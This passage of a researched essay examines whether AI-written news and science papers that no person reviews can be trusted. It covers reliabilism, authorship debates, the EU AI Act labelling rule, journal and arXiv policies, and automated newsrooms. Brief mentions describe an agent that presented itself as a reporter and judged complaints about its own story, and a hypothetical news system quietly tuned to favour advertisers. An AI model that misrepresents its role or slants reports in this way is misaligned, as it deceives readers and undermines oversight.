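- Expert judgement: the weakest of the four on its own, because an expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic.

Publishing could use similar checks. An operator could compare reported votes with official minutes, have a second system research the same story, or keep a record of corrections. Using a second system tests robustness only if the models differ enough that agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence or a common mistake. An operator could easily fail to meet this condition without noticing, because several agents running on one language model may all share its faults.

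Ordinary reliabilism requires people's methods to be reliable, but does not require people to know that they are. Durán and Formanek also require researchers who believe that a checking procedure works to have reasons for that belief. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households, and if the random number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however carefully the researchers inspect the rest. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer the question of where this chain of checks ends. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the approach from simulations to algorithms in general and counts research cultures among the signs of reliability. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability provides defeasible reasons to use an output, meaning that later evidence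 can override them.

Readers are in a worse position than researchers here. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* includes the public among those who must assess a system's trustworthiness rather than assume it, but a newspaper reader cannot audit an AI newsroom. A reader who believes the operator's claim that 99% of its stories are accurate is again taking somebody's word. A good record can remove the need for people to vouch for each story, but someone still has to vouch for the record unless it is open enough for outsiders to test.

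### When one error outweighs the record

In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) tries to answer a further objection, raised by Humphreys. Reliabilists count how often a system is right, but a single error may be grave enough to justify withdrawing confidence, even if it barely changes the average. Humphreys called these statistically insignificant but serious errors. Durán gives the example of face-recognition software that has always identified the right suspect and then places an innocent person at a crime scene.

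The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software was set to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small to hold it. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's different flight path.

Durán responds that errors like this show that one of the grounds for calling the system reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification would have caught the Ariane problem, so the software's good record was not enough reason to rely on it. He then sets out conditions under which users should suspend or revise their judgement of a system without waiting for a disaster.

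This is persuasive for Ariane, but it is uncomfortable for publishers. Suppose an AI outlet publishes 10,000 accurate stories about council meetings and then one that names an innocent man as a thief. Its accuracy is still 99.99%. A critic can accept that figure and reply that accurate stories about council meetings were never evidence that the outlet could be trusted with accusations of theft. A process is reliable only for a certain range of tasks, so a claim of reliability should state the range. The claim should also lapse, or at least be reviewed, when the operator replaces the underlying model, since much of the old record then belongs to a different system.

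### Does a machine assert anything?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give the fullest defence of the second premise, that an AI system cannot stand behind anything, in *The Testimony Gap*. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, in which asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. The speaker commits to giving reasons if challenged, accepting what follows from the claim, and behaving accordingly. A two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, has not really made the claim.

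Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Even if the bird is never wrong, it is working as a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady argue that AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks. They reason that only moral agents can be responsible for what they do, so machines, which are not moral agents, cannot assert or testify. Unless a human being vouches for the output, they conclude, it is "evidentially worthless".

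The last step goes too far. Brandom himself allows people to infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together, and such a correlation is surely evidence. Sparrow and Flenady respond that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it. This is true, but in saying so they concede that the inference can be good.

They also argue that machines cannot be responsible because responsibility is tied to remorse and punishment, which people recognise in one another's faces and bodies. Nothing, they say, would count as seeing remorse in a filing cabinet. They admit that this argument is controversial and do not rest their case on it. The parrot comparison also oversimplifies the question, because The Dissent's agent did respond to a reason when it corrected its story. But the agent had no stake in the outcome. It could not lose a job or a reputation, though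 the site's owner could lose their reputation.

Sparrow and Flenady are more permissive in practice than their premises suggest. They don't always require someone who vouches for a machine to explain how it works. It may be enough for a person whose judgement is respected by their peers to have observed the machine over time and found it reliable. Other people must be able to contest this endorsement, and the community can always withdraw it. So although Sparrow and Flenady make the most thorough argument against taking a machine's word, they end up accepting something very close to a track record, which a named person vouches for without anyone having to put their name to each story.

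Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, takes the middle position that machines can author messages but cannot answer for them. His example is a set of driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk. No engineer composed them and possibly no human had ever thought of them, so the content comes from the system. To count as an author in this sense, a machine must generate the message through its own processing and deliver it. The message must usually be relevant and responsive to evidence, and insincerity must be possible. Nickel thinks a machine can be designed to meet even the last condition. If a coffee company paid engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers passed its shops, the directions would be insincere. A news system that an operator had quietly tuned to favour advertisers would be a similar case.

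Nickel does not count translation and summarising software as authors, because such software only passes on what someone else wrote. An accurate machine summary of a council transcript would therefore be a medium, like a telephone, while a FARS paper reporting new experiments would have a machine author. Awkwardly, the report of a Concord vote that never took place would also have a machine author, because it had no other source.

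Koskinen summarises another intermediate idea, from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, that people can have "quasi-trust" in an instrument because they have expectations about how it ought to perform and don't merely predict what it will do. Freiman and Miller agree that this is not moral trust. The term describes reasonably well how users feel about a machine, but not when that feeling is justified.

### Putting the words in the operator's mouth

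If a machine cannot answer for its words, perhaps they should be attributed to whoever deployed it. Nickel calls this proxy speech. He compares it to a father, Bart, sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholewheat flour and letting her choose the brand and price. The girl speaks for herself in the shop, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought the flour should ask Bart. In the same way, a machine can produce the content of a statement while a person or company is responsible for it.

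The arrangement has to be clear beforehand. Nickel foresaw a case in which a company's automated system sold airline tickets at outdated prices, and the company then claimed that the agreements were not binding because they did not reflect its intentions. A publisher could make the same excuse for a false story. Saying that a machine produced the story may explain how the error happened, but as Sparrow and Flenady observe, it does not justify the claim.

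*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* doubts that naming an owner solves the problem, because commitments in speech hold between particular speakers. If a chatbot makes someone a promise or a claim, that person's entitlement is against the chatbot, not the distant company that owns it. This objection fits a long private conversation but seems weaker for published news, where readers are used to organisations speaking. The Economist has printed most of its articles without bylines since the nineteenth century, and its readers hold the magazine responsible. Its editors do read the articles, so the example shows only that an organisation can vouch for what it publishes without naming an individual. Whether it can sensibly vouch for something none of its members has seen depends on what it knows about the process that produced it.

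### Must an author take responsibility?

A version of this argument also appears in scientific publishing. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an influential body that advises journals, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". This assumes that an author must be able to take responsibility for a paper.

Levy (2025), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI cannot take responsibility but denies that authorship requires it. He assumes that by "responsibility" COPE means answerability, which for a paper includes standing behind its conclusions as the product of reliable methods. Many human authors fail this test. In a large medical study, the statistician may barely understand the hypothesis, and the doctor who ran one of the trial sites may have no useful opinion about the statistics. An influential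 set of criteria for medical journals nonetheless requires all authors to be accountable for every aspect of the work. Levy says a great many credited authors don't meet these criteria, including authors published in some of the journals that belong to the committee that issued them.

A weaker reading would require authors only to make sure that somebody investigates any questions about the paper. Levy replies that this asks too little, since a research coordinator who had contributed nothing to the ideas could do it. He sees three ways forward:

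1. Drop accountability as a requirement, and credit anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. AI systems might then already qualify as authors.
2. Enforce the strict criteria, and move many scientists into a lesser category that Levy calls "authorship-lite". In some large projects nobody would be left in the main one.
3. Require each author to be accountable only for their own contribution. Nearly all current human authors would pass, and AI would fail.

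Levy regards the third option as the least disruptive, so his paper is less radical than its title. Gert Helgesson and William Bülow, who replied in the same journal within two months of the paper going online in 2024, argue that this option is what the existing rule already means. On their reading, authors answer for the parts they are competent to judge, and must raise any problem they suspect elsewhere in the study and help to get it investigated. Helgesson and Eriksson took a similar position on fraud in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* (2017). They argue that it is unreasonable to hold every co-author, or any single one, morally responsible for all aspects of a fraudulent paper, and that teams should specify who is responsible for which tasks.

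Helgesson and Bülow make the stronger argument about authorship. The duty to speak up also answers Levy's point about the research coordinator, because it comes in addition to a real contribution to the research, not in place of one.

Part of the disagreement arises because "authorship" covers several roles. Habgood-Coote (2019), in *What's the Point of Authors?*, distinguishes five, including allocating credit, helping readers judge credibility and supporting accountability. An AI might deserve credit for doing the work without being able to provide accountability. The debate has since moved towards splitting these roles up. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, accepts that generative AI may force journals to separate them and to adopt different criteria for different kinds of output.

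The outcome of this debate, however, matters very little to a reader deciding whether to believe a paper. If journals adopted Levy's first option and listed an AI system as an author, the paper would be as reliable as before, but readers could no longer infer from the list of authors that anyone had agreed to answer for it.

### A paper with 5,154 authors

In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two large experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had 5,154 authors, and their names and institutions took up 24 of its 33 pages. Some had built parts of the detectors, others had written software to reconstruct particle paths, and others had worked on the statistics, so none of them could have vouched for the whole paper.

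The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg call research of this kind radically collaborative. Kukla's *Author TBD* (2012) argues that such research in medicine is "in an important sense unauthored". It even treats the scandal of drug companies hiring ghostwriters as an extension of accepted practice, because the official authors were often no better able to answer for the whole paper. Kukla regards this as a serious problem.

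The Higgs paper spread accountability across a group. At least roughly, each part of the paper had somebody who could answer for it, but nobody could answer for every part. If a critic had found an error in the calibration of a detector, the collaboration could have traced it to the people who did that work, and they could have explained it. The collaborations also reviewed and approved the paper as a single item before submitting it to a journal. So the paper had both sign-off and accountability, but no one person supplied both for the entire content.

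Some collaborations fail even the weaker test. Levy mentions sciences whose models were built up over so many years that nobody can now reconstruct the choices inside them. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argue that large projects need an explicit account of how the collaboration works, including its members' interests and values, because scientists at different sites may settle for different standards of evidence without anyone noticing.

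An AI-written paper also results from divided labour. Comparing its agents to thousands of anonymous co-authors supports the conclusion that people can be justified in believing a result that no individual can vouch for, but not that a paper can do without anyone who answers for any part of it. In a FARS paper, Analemma's engineers could answer for the design of the system, but no person ran the experiments or decided what they showed. Helgesson and Bülow would require a co-author to find out what went wrong, but nobody has that duty for a FARS paper, even though anyone can read the published logs.

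The Higgs result also had support that did not depend on anyone's word, because ATLAS and CMS measured the mass separately, with detectors of different designs, before combining their figures. This is close to what Durán and Formanek mean by robustness, and it would still support the result if all 5,154 authors refused to answer questions about it.

### What each view would demand

On the assurance view, an unreviewed AI publication needs a person or organisation that openly vouches to readers for what it publishes and can defend or withdraw it. An operator can promise to stand behind every story, but needs some basis for that promise. The philosopher Krista Lawlor, whose work Nickel discusses, describes an assurance as a guarantee against reasonable alternatives. If a story reports that a council voted on a project, an obvious alternative is that the council only discussed it. An operator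 who has not read the story can rule that out only if the system checks every reported vote against the recording or the minutes; otherwise, the operator is only offering to apologise for errors afterwards.

Sparrow and Flenady would want a qualified person to observe the system and vouch for it on that basis, in a way that others can challenge. Under Nickel's idea of proxy speech, the operator must accept the machine's words as its own before anything goes wrong. Redazione Zero's publisher has accepted that condition in principle, but readers cannot learn from this alone how often the site is right.

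Under computational reliabilism, a source can deserve trust even if no named person answers for it. That trust requires evidence of accuracy for each kind of claim, reasons to believe that the checks work, and a rule for suspending publication after a serious error. How much evidence is enough is partly a statistical question.

Those who follow Hardwig would be the hardest to satisfy. They could accept a machine-written paper as they accept an instrument's output, but they would presumably not count it as scientific knowledge until a scientist who could be blamed for it had examined and endorsed it. On this view, the 166 FARS papers are closer to raw data than to publications. The local version of authorship responsibility is a little easier to meet, because different people could answer for the code, the data and the conclusions, but each would have to know their part well enough to defend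 it.

A site with no traceable operator can meet only the reliabilist demand, and only if outsiders have tested enough of its output to know how often it is right.

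## What do the law and publishing rules require?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required operators to disclose when they use AI to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

The article does not ban unreviewed publication. An operator can let agents write, check and release thousands of stories that no human has seen, as long as each one carries a clear label. Other laws, such as defamation law, still apply to the content.

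### Which texts and publishers the rule covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, whether free or by subscription. Internal memos and messages to a small private group do not count. Matters of public interest can be local or national and include politics, public services, health and scientific developments that people may want to debate. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision. The summary needs a label even though a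 person wrote the article, unless someone also reviews the summary. If a chatbot summarises the news for one user who asked, this article of the law does not require a label.

The labelling duty falls on whoever decides whether and how to use the AI system, which is normally the operator, not its journalists or a platform that only hosts the text. Operators outside the EU must also comply if they foresee that people in the EU will read their output. RuntimeWire's founder makes the final decision on about six in ten stories, so if the site directs its stories at European readers, it would have to label at least the other four in ten.

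The rule applies less clearly to scientific papers. A publicly posted, machine-written paper on vaccine safety would seem to inform the public on a matter of public interest. But the Act excludes AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, along with their output, so the operator of a system like FARS might argue that its papers need no label. A scientist who drafts a paper with an ordinary chatbot could hardly argue this, because the chatbot was not built solely for research.

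### What counts as review

Either human review or editorial control is enough. Human review, as the Commission defines it, means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of a text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Academic peer review is one example. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body uses its power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as whether the facts are right and the sources trustworthy.

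The Commission does not accept any of the following as grounds for omitting the AI label: spelling and grammar checks, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or cursory approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance. It gives little argument for these exclusions, but if automated review counted, an operator could have a second model check the first and leave texts that no person had read unlabelled.

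The Act requires "human review or editorial control", and it is not clear that "human" applies to both. An operator might therefore argue that it exercises editorial control through the rules it writes and the automated checks that block bad stories. The Commission says that an editor or editorial body must exercise control over the content in practice, but a court could disagree.

A cursory approval doesn't qualify for the exemption, which assumes that somebody has looked for errors. With 44-second reviews, the publisher of Acutus would struggle to show that anyone had checked the facts. But authorities may find it hard to prove that a review was cursory, because publishing software can record that an editor pressed a button but not how closely the editor read. Workloads would be better evidence. An editor who approves 200 stories in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes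 for each, too little time to check a council story against the meeting minutes.

The exemption also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, because the editor hasn't approved the new text and it may contain new errors. For example, a tool that shortens a story for mobile phones might drop the word "proposed" from "proposed budget", turning a plan into a decision. Correcting a comma presumably doesn't end the exemption, because the Commission limits the rule to substantive changes.

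This creates a problem for automated corrections. If an agent like the one at The Dissent corrects a story that an editor had approved, it has changed the substance, so the story would need a label unless a person reviewed the correction. This applies even when the correction is right and benefits readers.

The exemption requires both human review and someone with editorial responsibility. The responsible party can be an individual, an editorial board or a company, as long as it has ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The Commission wants its identity and contact details to be easy to find, but nobody has to sign individual stories. An anonymous site would probably not qualify, even if its owner checked every word. Redazione Zero has a responsible publisher but no human review, so on the Commission's reading its stories need labels.

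### Three versions of a council story

Suppose three French news sites each publish an AI-written story about a town council's vote to build a sports hall. The company that owns each site accepts editorial responsibility and publishes its contact details.

- At the first site, a second AI system compares the story with the official minutes, finds no discrepancy and releases it. The site has to label the story because no person reviewed it.
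- At the second, an editor reads the story, corrects two misspelt names and approves it without opening the minutes. This story needs a label too. The Commission gives almost the same example, in which one AI system reviews another's articles and a human editor makes a superficial grammatical check.
- At the third, an editor checks the vote and the cost against the minutes, phones a councillor about an unclear sentence and then approves the story. It needs no label. That evening, an AI tool rewrites the opening paragraphs to include the history of the project. The site now has to add a label or have someone review the new version.

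The first story may well be the most accurate of the three, since the software consulted the minutes and the editor at the second site did not, but this makes no difference under the law. A story that an editor has checked conscientiously also needs no label, even if the editor missed an error.

### The label and the code of practice

The label must be noticeable and easy to understand, and readers must see it by the time they first see the text. A notice in the terms of use is not enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives operators a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission has since judged it adequate. Signatories use an icon or label with the letters "AI", for example near the headline.

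The code also covers operators who rely on the exemption. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that established media companies can use their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures they use for review, but they do not have to document the review of each text. This spares small publishers a good deal of paperwork, but it leaves an authority with little to examine if it suspects the reviews are a formality.

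On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to the part of the code that covers labelling. Most are not news publishers, but the list includes several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, such as Delfi and Dimokratia.gr. Other signatories include advertising agencies, the airline Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. An operator who does not sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

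Fines for breaking the labelling rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a local site with a turnover of €200,000 would face a fine of at most €6,000. Readers can complain to the national authority if they have grounds to think a site has broken the rule.

Under the code, the label's purpose is to inform readers of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But because of the exemption, if publishers label only what the law requires, a labelled story is one that no person has properly checked. The label is a less reliable sign that review is missing if cautious publishers also label reviewed stories, which they are free to do. An unlabelled story is harder still to interpret, because a journalist may have written it, an editor may have reviewed an AI draft, or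 the publisher may be breaking the law. Experiments have tested how readers respond to labels.

### Press codes, a bill and a union contract

Britain's largest press regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), judges complaints under the Editors' Code of Practice. The code requires publications to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Editors and publishers are responsible for applying the code to all their editorial material, so a newspaper cannot escape a complaint by saying that its software made the error.

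But the duty to take care does not require a person to read each item. A publisher facing an IPSO complaint about an error in an unreviewed story could argue that its automated checks were careful enough. That argument would not help under the EU exemption. Good automated checks count for more under the British approach, but only after someone has complained about an error. IPSO membership is also voluntary, so a new outlet built around AI need not join.

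A New York bill, the FAIR News Act, was much stricter. As introduced in early 2026, it required news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially written and to have an employee with editorial control review AI-generated news before publication. Article 50(4) lets a publisher review a story instead of labelling it, but this bill would require both and make unreviewed AI news unlawful. A law like this would probably be challenged under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, whose protection of press freedom limits the government's power to dictate what publishers print.

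Journalists can also obtain a right to human oversight by contract. Politico, an American political news organisation, had agreed with its journalists' union to give 60 days' notice of certain new uses of AI, and to subject AI used in newsgathering to human oversight and its ethical standards. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement with two AI products, one that published live summaries of political events and one that generated policy reports for subscribers. The ruling shows that a promise of oversight can be enforced, but only by the parties to the contract. The agreement gave no rights to any reader misled by the summaries, and an outlet with no journalists has no newsroom union to make such an agreement with.

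### Journals require a human author

Medical journals go further than the EU and require a human to take responsibility for a paper before they will publish it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose recommendations many other journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans ultimately responsible for reviewing any content that AI helps to generate and for making sure it is accurate.

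ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that authors should carefully review and edit machine-written text and tell the journal how they used AI. They should disclose AI used for writing in the acknowledgments, and AI used to collect data, run the analysis or produce figures in the methods section. Failure to disclose may count as misconduct. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may conceal their use of AI even when asked.

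These rules build on an older definition of authorship. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

1. Make a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the study, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Give final approval to the version that the journal will publish.
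4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about its accuracy or integrity get investigated and resolved.

Every author has to give final approval, which is per-item sign-off. Authors are also accountable for the paper, but they don't have to be able to defend every part of it themselves. They should know which co-authors are responsible for the other parts and have confidence in the integrity of those co-authors' work.

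Sign-off alone does not make someone an author. Suppose a doctor checks every number in a finished machine-written paper against the data and approves it. She has reviewed the paper critically and can agree to answer for it. But if she did not help design the study or gather, analyse or interpret any data, she has not made the substantial contribution that the criteria require. She could perhaps qualify by working through the results and reaching her own view of what they mean. Otherwise, a journal that applies the criteria strictly would have nobody to list as the author.

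The committee also says that citing AI-generated material as a primary source is not acceptable. The rule is probably aimed at authors who cite a chatbot's answer as evidence. Read literally, however, it would also stop a medical researcher from relying on an experiment that an AI system ran and wrote up, even if the code and logs were public.

COPE, whose members include journals in many fields besides medicine, takes a similar position. Besides its argument about responsibility, which philosophers dispute, COPE (2023) gives a legal reason for refusing to list AI tools as authors. The tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. COPE holds human authors fully responsible for the manuscript, including the parts a tool produced.

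A journal can also act after publication. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now recommends retraction when nobody can verify who wrote a paper or when there are serious concerns about accountability for the research. COPE counts undisclosed AI involvement among the misrepresentations that justify retraction. A journal could therefore retract a paper with correct results if its authors hid AI's involvement.

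Some outlets refuse certain AI papers no matter who signs them. Under SocOpen's *Moderation Policy*, SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers without peer review, rejects mass-produced AI papers and generic AI summaries. Its moderators do not evaluate papers thoroughly, so they have to spot such work fairly quickly. This is much harder when a machine-written paper reports a new analysis in competent prose than when the writing is poor or the summary adds nothing.

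### arXiv's suspensions

arXiv does not use peer review either, and it allows authors to use AI as a research tool. It has tightened its rules in stages. In October 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as Singh (2025) noted. Then in May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output.

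The evidence that nobody checked the output has to be incontrovertible. Besides invented references, Dietterich cited a leftover comment from the model with instructions to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. He argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper", 404 Media reported. Moderators flag the problem, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

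According to Dietterich, suspended authors who return must get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that this condition applies in only some cases and typically ends after three papers. The magazine presents the suspension as enforcement of an existing arXiv policy.

All co-authors who agreed to have their names on a paper share responsibility for it. If someone in a collaboration as large as those behind the Higgs paper posted a paper without clearance, arXiv would let the collaboration find and punish that person rather than suspend thousands of people, though arXiv might suspend that person too.

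The suspension punishes only visible carelessness, so authors who use software to remove fabricated references and stray comments can submit a paper they have never read with little risk. A critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) also doubted that arXiv's staff could police falsified or nonsensical papers on such a scale. Sigurðsson says that tools for detecting bad papers exist, but that they take a lot of work to test and deploy and soon become outdated as AI improves and authors adapt.

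### The cap on submissions

arXiv next tried to limit the number of papers, which a penalty for bad papers does little to reduce. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The September papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. She called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools.

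Rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three active submissions at once. A single person would need nearly seven years to post all 166 FARS papers. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone listed on it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

Boboris reports that repositories are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author, which the cap could limit. The cap would do little if the growth came from more people each submitting one or two papers.

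Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets its volunteer moderators' available time determine how much science it publishes. She argues that researchers who use AI or automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, and that their work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Her objection has force, because the cap treats a researcher with three sound papers the same as one with three worthless ones. But moderators would have to examine the papers to tell them apart, and they do not have time to do this for every submission.

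### A label or a closed door

An unreviewed AI news story can be published lawfully in the EU with a label, but a journal that follows the ICMJE criteria cannot publish an AI paper that no human author has approved, even with a label. Part of the reason for this difference is that journals only decide what they publish themselves, and a rejected author can post the paper elsewhere. A government that required human approval for all news would be deciding what anyone may publish, which is much harder to reconcile with a free press.

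People can also evade the two approaches in different ways. A news publisher who dislikes the label can have an editor skim each story and claim the exemption. A scientist who wants to publish a machine-written paper can put their own name on it and not say how they produced it. The scientist has more to lose by being honest, because admitting that nobody reviewed the paper would prevent its publication, whereas the news publisher only has to add an icon. Labelling rules may therefore lead to more truthful disclosure, unless labels drive readers away.

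Neither approach gives an operator credit for a good record. An outlet whose unreviewed stories contained half as many errors as an edited newspaper's would still have to label them, and journals would still require a human author even if other researchers had replicated every result from an AI research system. A reliabilist would find this hard to justify, but regulators and journal editors can defend it on practical grounds. They can ask who reviewed a text and expect an answer, whereas an error rate means little until outsiders agree on what counts as an error and check a fair sample of the work.

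## How do newsrooms already publish stories nobody has checked?

Years before language models could write news stories, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, was publishing thousands that nobody had read. In July 2014 it began automating its reports on companies' quarterly earnings, using software from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research. At first, editors checked every automated story and reported errors to Automated Insights, which adjusted the software. From October, AP published most of the stories without anyone reading them first. Its staff had written about 300 earnings stories a quarter, and automation raised that to more than 3,000.

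### Stories with gaps in them

People write the sentences of an earnings template in advance, leaving gaps for the company's name and figures and supplying different wordings for different outcomes, such as beating or missing analysts' expectations. If analysts expected a toolmaker to earn $1.20 a share and it earned $1.26, the software subtracts the first figure from the second and, because the result is positive, inserts the wording for a company that beat expectations.

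AP could let these stories run unreviewed because its editors had done most of the reviewing beforehand. They could read the template's possible sentences and test them on old results, so in effect they approved the form of the story once. The figures also came from a single supplier in labelled fields, so the software never had to work out whether a number was profit or revenue. Each story ended with a note that software had generated it.

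A template can't detect that a result looks odd. In July 2015 an automated AP story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year, although the value of an investor's holding had roughly doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, so someone who began the year with one share now had seven, each worth about two sevenths of the old price, or 71% less. The arithmetic was right, but the software wasn't set up to account for share splits.

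The Los Angeles Times had a similar program for earthquakes, called Quakebot, written by the journalist and programmer Ken Schwencke. When the US Geological Survey sent an alert for an earthquake above a certain magnitude, Quakebot put the place, time and size into a prepared text. An editor normally released the draft, so the process was less automated than AP's for earnings stories. In March 2014 the newspaper published a report of a Los Angeles earthquake online within about three minutes.

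In June 2017 Quakebot wrote a report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, and an automated tweet announced it to the newspaper's followers. The earthquake had happened in 1925. A researcher had been correcting its recorded location, and the Geological Survey's system sent out the revision as a new event, dated 2025. The newspaper deleted the tweet and explained the mistake.

Both faults are simple to fix. A programmer can adjust share prices for splits, and a rule that rejects any earthquake dated in the future would have stopped the false alarm and should prevent another like it.

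### When software chooses the words

Editors cannot review in advance every sentence a language model might write. Quakebot could get an earthquake's size wrong, but it could not report that a council had voted to fund a sports field, because nobody had written that sentence for it. A language model can write it about any council, even if no vote took place. Its mistakes are also harder to fix permanently. If it reports a discussion as a vote in one story, a new instruction may not prevent the same mistake in the next, so the operator has to keep testing.

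The newer systems read press releases, other outlets' reports and meeting transcripts instead of one feed with labelled fields, and these sources may be wrong or contradict one another. The systems also choose what to cover, and a model's choice of the day's five most important stories is much harder to inspect than Quakebot's threshold, which was a number anyone could look up and dispute.

### A day at Redazione Zero

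Redazione Zero, the Italian site whose publisher reads nothing before it appears, has tried to replace an editor with a sequence of checks. According to Kahn, two AI agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news independently every morning, and automated checks filter what they find. Using two companies' models makes it less likely that one model's blind spot will determine what the site covers. It protects much less against a false report that many outlets have already repeated, since both agents will probably find it.

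The system then chooses its stories and writes them under the site's editorial charter. The charter is public, so readers can hold the site to it. AI verifiers check the facts and stop any article that fails. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Few newspapers explain their selection every day. But this explanation deserves some caution, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice even if that reason played no part in it.

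The ban on crime and court reporting removes the stories most likely to ruin somebody's reputation. The charter also forbids drug dosages and anything that would identify a minor. Emilio Salmeri, the publisher, told Kahn that the strictest rules apply where his own responsibility is greatest. That is a sensible way to limit harm, but it doesn't make the remaining stories more accurate. The ban also leaves readers without a basic part of the news, and its boundary can be hard to draw. If a minister resigns over a bribery charge, the system has to classify the story as politics or crime.

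People get involved only after publication. Readers can challenge an article and receive a response within 48 hours, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted summary of Kahn's article, edited by Abu-Fadel. Salmeri himself then decides whether to correct or withdraw the article. He said the system "does not rule on its own conduct." At The Dissent, by contrast, the agent that presented itself as the reporter also handled the complaint.

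Redazione Zero has published four corrections. One involved what Abu-Fadel calls a misinterpreted fact-check, which may mean that the system misread a fact-checking article. Such articles repeat a false claim to refute it, so a careless summary can present the claim as true. A verifier that checked only whether the claim appeared in the source would let the story through.

### Four other newsrooms

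The other outlets in Kahn's article involve people more closely in the work, though not always at the same stage. RuntimeWire covers technology companies from the United States, and Moj Kraj covers towns and villages in Croatia. Tucson Daily Brief covers Tucson, Arizona, and Journal Métro is in Montreal.

| Outlet | Choosing and drafting | Before release | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redazione Zero | AI agents, under a public charter | AI verifiers can block a story | Emilio Salmeri, publisher |
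| RuntimeWire | Founder spots about half the stories, and AI does much of the research and writing | Founder decides on about six in ten, and agents release the rest | Ryan Merket, founder and editor-in-chief |
| Moj Kraj | AI drafts about 100 stories a day from more than 2,000 sources | Drafts must reach a minimum score | Tihomir Jauk, publisher |
| Tucson Daily Brief, morning roundup | Software, from other outlets' reports and official releases | Nobody reads the finished roundup | Nicholas De Leon, founder |
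| Tucson Daily Brief, council meetings | Software drafts from a transcript | De Leon checks, edits and approves every draft | Nicholas De Leon, founder |
| Journal Métro | AI drafts the story | The editor verifies every draft | Olivier Robichaud, editor-in-chief |

Every outlet has a named person in the last column, so they differ mainly in how much that person knows about a story when it appears. Robichaud, Journal Métro's only human hire, has at least seen everything he answers for, but the paper can publish only as much as he has time to verify. Salmeri's outlet has no such limit, but he may first learn what a story said when a reader complains.

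### Speed at RuntimeWire

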